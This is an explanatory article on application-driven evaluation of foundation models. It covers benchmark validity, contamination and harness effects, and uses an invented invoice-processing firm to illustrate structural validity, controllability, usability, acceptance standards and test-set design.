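# Evaluating Foundation Models for Real Applications: Why Application Criteria Differ from Benchmark Scores

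## What it means to judge a model by its application

Application-driven evaluation means testing an AI model in the workflow it will serve, or a close imitation of it, against that workflow's requirements. In benchmarking, the more familiar practice, researchers give many models the same tasks, score the answers by a fixed rule and compare the totals. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers read them. A firm that plans to use a model for some of its paperwork also needs to know whether the output will fit its software, whether staff can change the model's behavior when a policy changes, and whether the people who use it get acceptable work done.

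### Models, benchmarks and scores

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a text generator that could do many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. The foundation models that matter for office work are mostly large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. A developer can adapt one by training it further on examples of the task, but often writes only a prompt, the instructions sent with each request.

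A single foundation model can be used in hundreds of products, and its developer cannot have considered each one. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) therefore want evaluation to establish how well a model meets people's needs in each kind of use.

A benchmark holds the tasks constant and lets the model vary. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One of them appears in Inspect's *GPQA*, a page of documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick, from four energy differences, the one that would let a physicist tell the states apart. The answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. A state that lasts only 10⁻⁹ seconds has an energy blurred by nearly 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and the other three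 options are all smaller than that blur. The prompt tells the model to reply with the word "ANSWER", a colon and a letter, and nothing else. A program compares the letter with the key and records a one or a zero. The score is the share of ones:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ 198

A model with 190 right answers thus scores 96.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 96.3%, in Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Experts with doctorates reach 65%. A grader is whoever or whatever scores an output, which can be a human expert, another model or, as here, a program that compares letters. A strict program would give zero to a model that chose the right option but explained it in a sentence, so even this simple score measures both knowledge of physics and adherence to a format.

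The figure is also fairly imprecise because the benchmark has only 198 questions. If they are a sample from a larger pool of similar questions, the standard error of an accuracy *p* over *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 percentage points at 77%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model, gpt-oss, averaged from 74% to 80% on this benchmark under different prompts and temperature settings, which control how much chance enters the wording, and that these differences could not be distinguished from chance. The February 2026 *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on these exact questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider pool.

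People use the words "evaluation" and "benchmark" differently. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. It calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The wider sense is more useful here because much of the testing that a firm needs involves no benchmark. The guide also explains construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

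### The model and the configuration

People always test and use a model through other software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes two kinds of software called a "harness". An evaluation harness runs the test by handing out the tasks, recording each step, grading the results and adding them up. An agent harness, or scaffold, passes inputs to the model, carries out its calls to tools such as a search function or a database, and returns the results. The word "harness" alone is best kept for the testing software.

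A configuration is the model together with the prompt, the tools, the software library that connects them (including any agent harness) and the settings. Evaluators test configurations and firms deploy them, but a ranking that lists only model names omits most of these details.

Researchers disagree about how much the omission matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, when models are of similar strength, the agent harness often affects the result more than the model does. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under that harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

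Scores on office tasks can vary by a similar amount. In *OfficePrism*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company with 420 tasks in seven business functions, including finance and procurement. They ran ten models in five agent harnesses, with two ways of presenting the tools. For a given model and presentation, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 8.6 points. The scores for qwen3.6-plus ranged from 53.6% to 69.0%. Each configuration ran only once, so chance accounts for some of this variation. But suppose repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the figure Liu and Han (2026) cite in *What Does a Harness Buy?* for a coding benchmark of similar size. Five runs of one unchanged configuration would then differ by about 3.5 points from best to worst, well below the median gap of 8.6.

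There is also good evidence that the choice of model affects scores much more than the choice of agent harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, changing the harness moved scores by less than one point on average, while the models' mean scores spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares scores across many benchmarks and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Liu and Han also reran the same configuration unchanged, a control that most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard coding tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they repeated the same configuration.

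Yet some pairings of model and harness in Liu and Han's data broke the pattern badly. The agent harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals with one model, whose replies hit a length limit and went unfinished, but 14 points above one of those rivals with another model. Averages over many models hide effects like these. A firm runs one model in one configuration, so it should test that combination and describe all of it in the test record.

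### An invoice workflow

In an invented example, a firm receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month as PDF files in dozens of layouts, and four clerks type them into its accounting software. The firm wants a model to read each invoice, fill in a record with six fixed fields and route the invoice to the person who must approve it. Department heads approve totals up to €5,000, and the finance director approves anything higher. The configuration consists of a language model, a prompt with the field definitions and the routing rule, a tool that extracts text from the PDF, and a small program that passes the record to the accounting software.

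One invoice from a paper merchant shows a net amount of €4,200.00, tax of €840.00 and a total of €5,040.00. Here are the correct record and two records that a model might produce.

| Field | Correct record | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | 20418 | 20418 | 20418 |
| Invoice number | H-7731 | H-7731 | H-7731 |
| Invoice date | 2026-11-03 | 2026-11-03 | 2026-11-03 |
| Purchase order | 1187 | 1187 | 1187 |
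| Total in euros | 5040.00 | 4200.00 | € 5.040,00 |
| Approver | Finance director | Department head | Finance director |

Output B has the facts right, but the import fails because the accounting software accepts only a plain number in the total field. The output lacks **structural validity**. An output is structurally valid if the receiving software can parse it and it has the form the recipient requires, regardless of its content. This form is often a schema, a written specification of the fields a record must have and the kind of value each may hold.

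Output A loads without error. Every field holds a value of the right kind, and no check on form can reveal that the model copied the net amount in place of the total. The output lacks **task correctness**, which is whether the content is right for its source and purpose. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tests the distinction between valid form and task correctness in a controlled study that includes synthetic invoices among its tasks. This valid but wrong output is more dangerous for the firm than Output B, which stops at the import, where someone will see it. Output A goes to a department head who has no authority to approve it, and if nobody compares it with the PDF, the firm underpays its supplier by €840.

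Structural validity is usually a gate: an output must pass it regardless of its other scores. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of AI-generated workflows on a business platform, graded meaning only in structurally valid workflows, on the grounds that a user would discard an invalid one and try again.

**Controllability** is how reliably a user or developer can get a specified property or change in the output without unwanted changes elsewhere. Suppose the firm raises the department heads' limit to €6,000, and a clerk edits that one line of the prompt. The paper merchant's invoice should now go to the department head, with the other five fields unchanged, and the output for a €9,000 invoice should be exactly the same as before. If the new limit works but the model starts leaving out purchase-order numbers, the edit has had an unwanted effect. An evaluator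 can't detect this from a single output, so they have to run the same invoices before and after the edit and compare the records. Controllability doesn't guarantee correctness. If the clerk types €60,000 by mistake, a perfectly controllable system will route invoices by that limit.

**Usability** is how well the intended users reach their goals with the system in their own setting, counting results, effort and satisfaction. For this firm, it means that the clerks finish faster and make no more errors than they do now. Suppose typing in an invoice takes three minutes. The model produces a correct, valid record in seconds, but the screen doesn't show where on the page each value came from, so the clerk has to open the PDF and search for every figure, which takes four minutes. The system then fails on usability even though its record for the paper merchant is perfect. A system that makes occasional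 mistakes may still save time if the clerk can spot and fix them at a glance.

A model's work is good enough when it meets an acceptance standard, the level of quality at which the person responsible would use the work without sending it back. For invoices, that person might be the head of accounts, who could tolerate a missing purchase-order number on a small invoice but refuse any wrong total.

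The criteria also differ in how much effort they take to test. Liao and Xiao borrow a scale from research on explaining AI decisions. At the low end, an evaluator computes a proxy measure without human participants. In the middle, people do a simplified task, such as rating outputs. At the high end, called application-grounded evaluation, people do their real tasks with the real application. A program can check the form of all 2,000 invoice records overnight. It can also compare records before and after a rule change, once someone has specified what should differ. Finding out whether the clerks work faster requires a test with clerks processing real invoices at their own desks. NIST took a similar step in its ARIA testing programme, where the evaluation plan (NIST, 2024) widened the object of study from the model to "the combined system of models and people".

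Two of these terms have other meanings in related fields. In psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, "structural validity" concerns whether a test's scores reflect the dimensions of the trait it measures. In AI safety, "control" often means containing a system that may resist its operators, whereas controllability here means steering a model's output.

The three criteria are a convenient grouping, and no standards body has set them. *From Prompt to Pipeline* (2025), which evaluates AI-written workflows for bioinformatics, uses correctness, completeness and usability. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) includes cost, speed and security in a much longer list. The invoice firm could not ignore cost, speed or security either. A configuration might satisfy every clerk and still cost more per invoice than the clerks' time it saves is worth, or send suppliers'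 bank details to a server that the firm's contracts forbid it to use.

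## Why a benchmark score does not settle whether a model suits a job

Benchmark scores carry useful information, but they don't settle which model the invoice firm should buy. Choosing the highest-scoring model could save the firm weeks of testing. That would make sense if the benchmark measured the ability it is named for, its tasks resembled the firm's work, its scoring rule rewarded what the head of accounts wants, and the score meant the same today as when the benchmark came out. Each of these conditions fails often enough that the firm can't take it for granted.

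### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark usually has a broad name, such as a test of "reasoning", and a narrow set of questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the link between name and questions in 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that plainly did not fit, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered 21 questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on the results.

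GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A program checks whether the model's final answer to each problem exactly matches the key. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and because some of the rise in scores probably came from models having already seen the questions.

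Many benchmarks in the review were less well supported. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases readers could not tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

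A benchmark's choice of questions can mislead a buyer even when the answer key is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A model that processes supplier invoices would have to handle whatever amounts appear on them.

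They make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, isolate it from other abilities, choose a representative sample of tasks and disclose the weaknesses of any dataset they reuse. Makers should also check for contamination (test questions in a model's training data), report statistical uncertainty, analyse models' errors and justify the benchmark's relevance to real applications.

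The advice on isolating an ability suits a researcher better than a buyer. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a structured output format, and Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't lower a model's reasoning score. The invoice firm can't set formatting aside, because its records must have a valid structure.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including several that buyers see most often. Its judgments are also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that nearly every benchmark had at least one weakness.

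### Which work benchmarks cover

Even a valid benchmark helps the invoice firm only if it tests something like invoice processing. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each test item to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it.

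By this count, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or 4.9%. Only 208 occupations had at least one covered task, and those averaged between four and five, while a typical occupation has roughly 20 tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Benchmark coverage is uneven across fields. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations had at least one task covered, compared with 21 of 51 in office and administrative work and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which is about as exposed to AI. Mercor concludes that benchmark makers started with the largest labor markets and neglected smaller, middle-income office jobs.

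Mercor has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it could sell products to fill the gaps on the map. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs the company, announces $750 million in new funding and describes its plan to sell evaluations and training data to ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. Mercor also chose the 29 benchmarks, included its own, left out those that leading models had already mastered and capped the number in each job family. It acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The 90% figure is therefore probably too high, but the cap lowers measured coverage most in the best-covered fields, so the contrast between software and clerical work would likely be sharper without it.

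A benchmark that covered accounts-payable work would not fully solve the firm's problem. It would use other suppliers' layouts and another company's approval limits, so the firm would still have to find out how the model handles its own.

### Passing tests and producing acceptable work

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can score because automatic scoring is fast and consistent. Software suits this approach best because programmers already write automatic tests for their code. METR, a research organisation, has twice compared such tests with the stricter standard of whether maintainers could merge the new code into their project.

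In *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. The model's code passed all of the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then inspected 15 of the model's submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its core function that the hidden tests had missed.

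METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole job. The model's work was useful but not yet ready to use. These are rough estimates by METR's own researchers, who had not written the original code, and both projects have unusually high standards.

A submission had to meet every requirement, which makes acceptance much rarer than success on any single requirement. The same arithmetic applies to invoices. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fills in each of the six fields correctly 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. It would get a whole record right about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). About 117 of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices would contain a mistake, even though the model would score 99% on a benchmark that graded each field separately.

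For its second comparison, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified, then the most widely quoted coding benchmark. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. Most of the AI-written changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

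The adjusted approval rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

This study is stronger than the earlier one because it used actual maintainers, hid who wrote the code and measured how inconsistent the reviewers were. But it gave the models only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The five models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the 24-point gap can't be applied to current models. However, the tests still check only whether the code works, while a maintainer also has to look after it, so the reason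 for the gap has not changed.

### How a benchmark loses its value

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from public software projects and selected 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

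Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description.

OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for models, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10% now looks too low.

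The other reason was contamination. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce specific details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix when given only its identification number. Contamination also makes flawed tests more harmful, because a model that has seen the original fix can use the function name a test requires, such as "get_annotation", even when the problem description doesn't give it. A higher score at the top of the ranking could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers.

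OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare agent harnesses. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If no model could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed about 70%, so the 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes.

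A benchmark can also lose value when developers improve their models on its style of task without training on its questions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, a test of professional work, for OpenAI from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Mercor has since added private tasks, and it publishes each model's scores on both the original and the private tasks.

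| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder questions or stricter grading could explain why every score fell, but they don't so easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first. The other models may have benefited more from earlier exposure to the public tasks, although Mercor's scores don't prove this and the company sells private evaluations. A buyer who relied on the public ranking would have placed Fable 5 last among these five models.

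### Realism and cost

Benchmark makers could avoid many of these problems by testing models on real work with real users, but such tests are slow and expensive. Liao and Xiao treat the choice of an evaluation method as a trade-off between realism and cost, and divide realism into two kinds. Context realism is how closely the test resembles the situation in which people will use the model. Human requirement realism is how well the scoring reflects what those people need.

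Their example is a tool that summarises someone's emails and chats to help them reply. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps in writing the next message. A standard benchmark might have the model summarise news articles and compare its output with sentences that journalists wrote. This is cheap, but it uses the wrong kind of text and doesn't measure two of the three needs. Human raters improve the scoring because they can judge whether a summary reads well, but they can't judge whether it would help with a reply unless they know who is replying and why. A field study, in which people use the tool for their own messages, is the most realistic in both the text it uses and the needs it measures, and is usually the most expensive. Simulated users fall in between, provided that researchers have checked the simulation against how real users behave.

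Liao and Xiao accept evaluation methods that need fewer resources than field studies for early development, when the aim is to weed out poor options, and for initial academic work on a new algorithm. They consider it irresponsible for an organisation to release a system widely after using these methods alone. They also want field studies to improve these methods. If a field study shows that users mainly need help with their replies, raters can score that help, and researchers can then check whether an automatic measure agrees with the raters.

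Besides costing more, realistic trials give researchers less control over what they measure, and the results may not apply elsewhere. A month's trial with the invoice firm's four clerks could show that a configuration works for them but reveal little about whether it would work at another company. Benchmarks offer more control but are less realistic, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

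One objection is that evaluators should measure general abilities such as language and reasoning, much as schools use standardised tests. Liao and Xiao reply that education researchers validate such tests by checking how well the scores predict a person's later success. Without similar evidence, a firm can't tell from a model's score on a supposed intelligence test how the model will do at work.

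### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark costs little to run once it exists, anyone with access to the tasks can repeat it, and it gives models from rival companies the same test. No firm could run its own trial of every new model. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI who builds benchmarks, expects people to keep using them because they want a quick way to tell which of two models is better and would be much worse off with no working benchmarks.

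His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, defends a narrow reading of the scores. A model that does well on a benchmark will do well on similar tasks, unless its developer cheated by training on the test. A high score on GPQA Diamond means the model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but the benchmark does not measure whether it can do a scientist's job. Burnham adds that GPQA, which dates from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, meaning that the best models came close to the maximum score. Even then, it still showed what those models could reliably do.

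Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to put many of them on one scale. The pattern gives the invoice firm some reason to expect more from a model that does well on law, coding and science, even if none of those tests includes an invoice. Burnham cautions that researchers don't know how much of this breadth comes from general ability and how much from developers adding more kinds of tasks to the training data. If the second explanation matters more, a high-scoring model will be less dependable on a task unlike any it was trained on.

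There is also good evidence that models with higher scores can do more work. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimated that GPT-3.5 could complete software tasks that took a person about 30 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. In METR's study with maintainers, approval rates rose with test scores, though perhaps more slowly. This result is especially useful because the maintainers applied their own standard rather than the benchmark's.

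Accounting, which is closer to the invoice firm's business, shows a similar rise. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants for Mercor and had them do simplified versions of tasks from one of Mercor's benchmarks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and 3 hours. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had scored near zero and GPT-5 about 69%. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 attempts and took less than 10 minutes each time. There were only four tasks, all well defined, and Mercor wrote them. Still, the result is some evidence that benchmark progress can matter for office work.

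Barton also points out that AI has so far added little or nothing to US productivity growth. The two Epoch researchers interpret this kind of gap differently. Burnham thinks people have read too much into the scores. A GDPval task, for example, comes with the necessary documents and requires a finished file, while an employee often has to find out what the task is and who has the information. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to have far larger economic effects than it did. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, and that more realistic benchmarks will also keep disappointing people in the same way. On either view, a firm should expect its own results to fall short of the published ones until it has evidence otherwise.

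### What a buyer can infer from a score

A firm can use benchmark scores to draw up a rough shortlist. A model far behind its rivals on several recent benchmarks is unlikely to be the best choice for a demanding job, provided that at least one of those benchmarks has private tasks and one is close to the firm's own work. The inference is stronger when the gap is large and the evaluators used the same harness for every model. A lead of two or three points on a single public benchmark is too small to rule out the lower-scoring model, because flawed questions, contamination or chance could account for it.

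Suppose the invoice firm is considering five models, again with invented scores. Three score between 84% and 87% on a test of office tasks, a much cheaper one scores 79%, and the last scores 52%. The firm can reasonably drop the last, but it should keep considering the cheaper model, because reading six fields from an invoice may be easier than most of the benchmark's tasks. If all four remaining models can do it, the others' higher scores on harder tasks don't matter to the firm.

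The model that scored 87% will not necessarily process 87% of the firm's invoices correctly. The benchmark has a different mix of tasks, and the overall score does not show which errors the model will make. A wrong purchase-order number and a wrong invoice total might lower the score equally, although the head of accounts would tolerate only the first. The firm also cannot conclude from the scores that the model's records will load into its accounting software, that a change to the approval limit will leave the other fields unchanged, or that a clerk will catch a wrong total before the firm pays. It has to test those things on its own invoices, with its own software and staff.

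## Turning a workflow into criteria and test cases

Before the invoice firm can test a configuration on its own invoices, it has to decide what counts as a failure and which invoices to use. A vendor can't decide this for the firm, because that depends on who relies on each record and how much a mistake would harm them. The firm starts by mapping the work and listing what can go wrong. It then sets its requirements, draws test cases from past invoices and holds back most of the cases for a final test. All figures about the firm are again invented.

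### Mapping the work and its failures

The map shows each step from an invoice's arrival to its payment, and who or what receives each output. The accounting software is only the first recipient of the model's record. The approving manager should see only invoices that they have the authority to approve. The supplier needs the full amount on time, and the auditor needs to know who approved the payment. If nobody uses a field, the firm can drop it instead of testing it.

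Documents alone won't complete the map, because some of what employees know is never written down. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for businesses, therefore includes a simulated client whom the developer has to question. A clerk at the invoice firm might know that one haulier prints the year's running total in bold at the foot of the page, where other suppliers print the amount due. The firm can learn such things by having someone sit with the clerks for a morning and ask about every exception they handle.

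Next comes a list of failures with a cost for each. A record that fails to load costs about €2, because a clerk types in the invoice by hand as before. A missing purchase-order number costs €3 in clerks' time. A wrong supplier number costs €150 on average, because someone has to recover the money from the wrong company. The monthly cost of each kind of failure is

invoices per month × failure rate × cost per failure

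If 4% of records lack a purchase-order number, the firm loses 2,000 × 0.04 × €3 = €240 a month. If 0.5% have the wrong supplier number, it loses €1,500 a month. A plain count of errors would make the missing purchase-order numbers look eight times as bad as the wrong supplier numbers.

The list of failures should also include changes that nobody asked for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 simulated business tasks, in fields such as retail and car insurance, in which an agent succeeds only if it updates the right records without side effects. The invoice model can do little damage of this kind because it only fills in a record. If the firm later let it edit supplier details, the list would need to include overwriting a bank account number.

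### Gates and the acceptance standard

Some failures should rule out a configuration regardless of its other benefits. The head of accounts would reject one that routed large invoices past the finance director, however many hours it saved, so correct approval is a pass-or-fail gate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat safety the same way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They average an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They treat safety violations as hard constraints instead.

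A gate can apply to one record or to the whole configuration. A record that doesn't load fails its gate, but the firm can tolerate a few such failures at €2 each. An unauthorised approval during the test is enough to reject the whole configuration. The firm should set few gates of this stricter kind, because each one makes the firm more likely to reject a system that would do better than its present process. It can score the other requirements, such as the clerks' time, and trade them off against each other.

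The acceptance standard then needs precise wording, so that two people who grade the same record reach the same verdict. The head of accounts writes:

> The record can go to the approver unchanged. The supplier number, invoice number, total and approver are right. The date is the date of issue. The purchase-order number is right, or it is blank and the total is under €500.

Two clerks can test the criteria by applying them to the same 50 records without conferring, and any disagreement points to unclear wording. Output that can take many acceptable forms, such as a written report, needs a longer rubric and a more elaborate grading method.

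The clerks' work is a sensible starting point for the threshold. Suppose a check of their past records finds that 95% meet the standard. If the firm required 99.9% from the model, it might reject a model that does better than the clerks, while a 90% threshold would let through one that does worse, so the firm requires at least 95%.

### Drawing cases from real work

Past work is a better source of test cases than invented examples, because people who make up test invoices tend to make them tidy. Alibaba.com, a wholesale trading site, used records of past work to build a benchmark for online commerce, which it released in August 2026 as RealReplicaBench and was calling CommerceAgentBench by September. According to *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, by the AI blogger 数字生命卡兹克, the company started with about 1.6 million conversations, organised them into 200,000 workflows and picked out some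 2,000 of high commercial value. From these it derived 107 tasks that it could reproduce and whose results it could judge.

In one task, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to find a supplier for an aluminium laptop stand. The specification is spread over ten emails and changes along the way. The agent must find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20, label the winning quote, flag three suspicious requests to change a bank account, draft a reply, schedule a meeting and write a summary file. A program then inspects the mailbox, the calendar and the file with 23 groups of checks, and any failed check reduces the task's score to zero. According to 爱范儿's *拒绝「差不多」，电商模型测评迎来「最严厉的父亲」* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 60 of the 107 tasks in one general agent harness, 65 in another and 66 in Alibaba's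 own.

The last filter, reproducibility, kept only about one in 19 of the valuable workflows. A task is reproducible if the evaluators can rebuild the same mailbox and the same shipping prices for every run. Otherwise, they can't compare two models fairly. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 customer-management tasks, similarly checks that a reference solution reaches the required end state from a fresh start. This guards against impossible tasks like those that undermined some coding benchmarks.

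But the filter tends to remove work that is hard to reproduce, such as negotiating with a supplier who may walk away. It also tends to remove work that a program can't easily judge, such as writing a product description that will sell or settling a dispute that two experienced managers would decide differently. Choosing a supplier is hard to judge too, because a choice that looks right on the day may turn out badly six months later. The remaining tasks have a definite end state and may be easier than the ones removed. The preference for valuable workflows probably has the opposite effect, because it removes simple chores. *DuMateBench* (2026) has the same bias toward harder work because it discards user sessions with a single exchange or little use of tools and files. Nobody has measured the net effect, so a merchant can't assume that an agent scoring 62% would finish 62% of the merchant's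 own work.

The president of Alibaba.com draws bolder conclusions in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026), which reports that different models led in different categories of work and advises businesses to delegate the kinds of work with high pass rates. The seven categories have only about 15 tasks each, so one task changes a model's pass rate in a category by nearly 7 percentage points, and chance could easily change which model leads.

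Alibaba also has a commercial interest in the results. The benchmark's makers develop Accio Work, a commerce agent with more than 50,000 paying merchants, as reported by 程 (2026) in *阿里国际智能体已有超5万付费商家，能力正式向国内电商开放*. Six models passed more than half the tasks in Accio's harness, compared with two in the open-source harness PI, and the team plans to use the benchmark to train models and choose them for its customers. However, the tasks are public, and the top model came from another company. A buyer can use the tasks while waiting for someone outside Alibaba to confirm the advantage of Accio's harness.

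The invoice firm has an easier job because its past invoices come with the records that clerks typed. It draws 300 invoices at random from the last 12 months, each with the same chance of selection, so the share of acceptable records in the sample estimates the share in the whole stream. The old records can contain errors, so a second clerk should check every case where the model and the old record differ, along with a few where they agree, in case both are wrong.

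A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of invoices are credit notes, 300 invoices will include about three, and one sample in 20 will have none. The firm therefore adds 100 awkward cases, including credit notes, poor scans and totals close to €5,000, and reports them separately. Suppose a configuration gets 291 of the 300 random invoices right and 80 of the 100 awkward ones. Its accuracy on the firm's normal mix is 97%. Pooling the two groups would give 93%, which is too low because awkward cases are far more common in the test than among the invoices the firm receives.

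These 400 invoices form the held-back set, which the developer must not see. The firm draws another 100 as a working set for writing and adjusting the prompt. Repeatedly adjusting the prompt until it handles those 100 will raise its score on them more than its score on new invoices. Choosing among several configurations has a similar effect. If five configurations were each right 90% of the time and their errors on 100 invoices were independent, the highest of the five scores would average between 93% and 94%. The firm should also keep a few suppliers out of the working set, since a prompt that works on one invoice from a supplier will probably work on that supplier's others.

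### Why criteria change once people see outputs

The working set also helps the firm finish its criteria, because people rarely know exactly what they want until they have graded some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine people who used language models in their jobs evaluated a prompt that extracted named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad.

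Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

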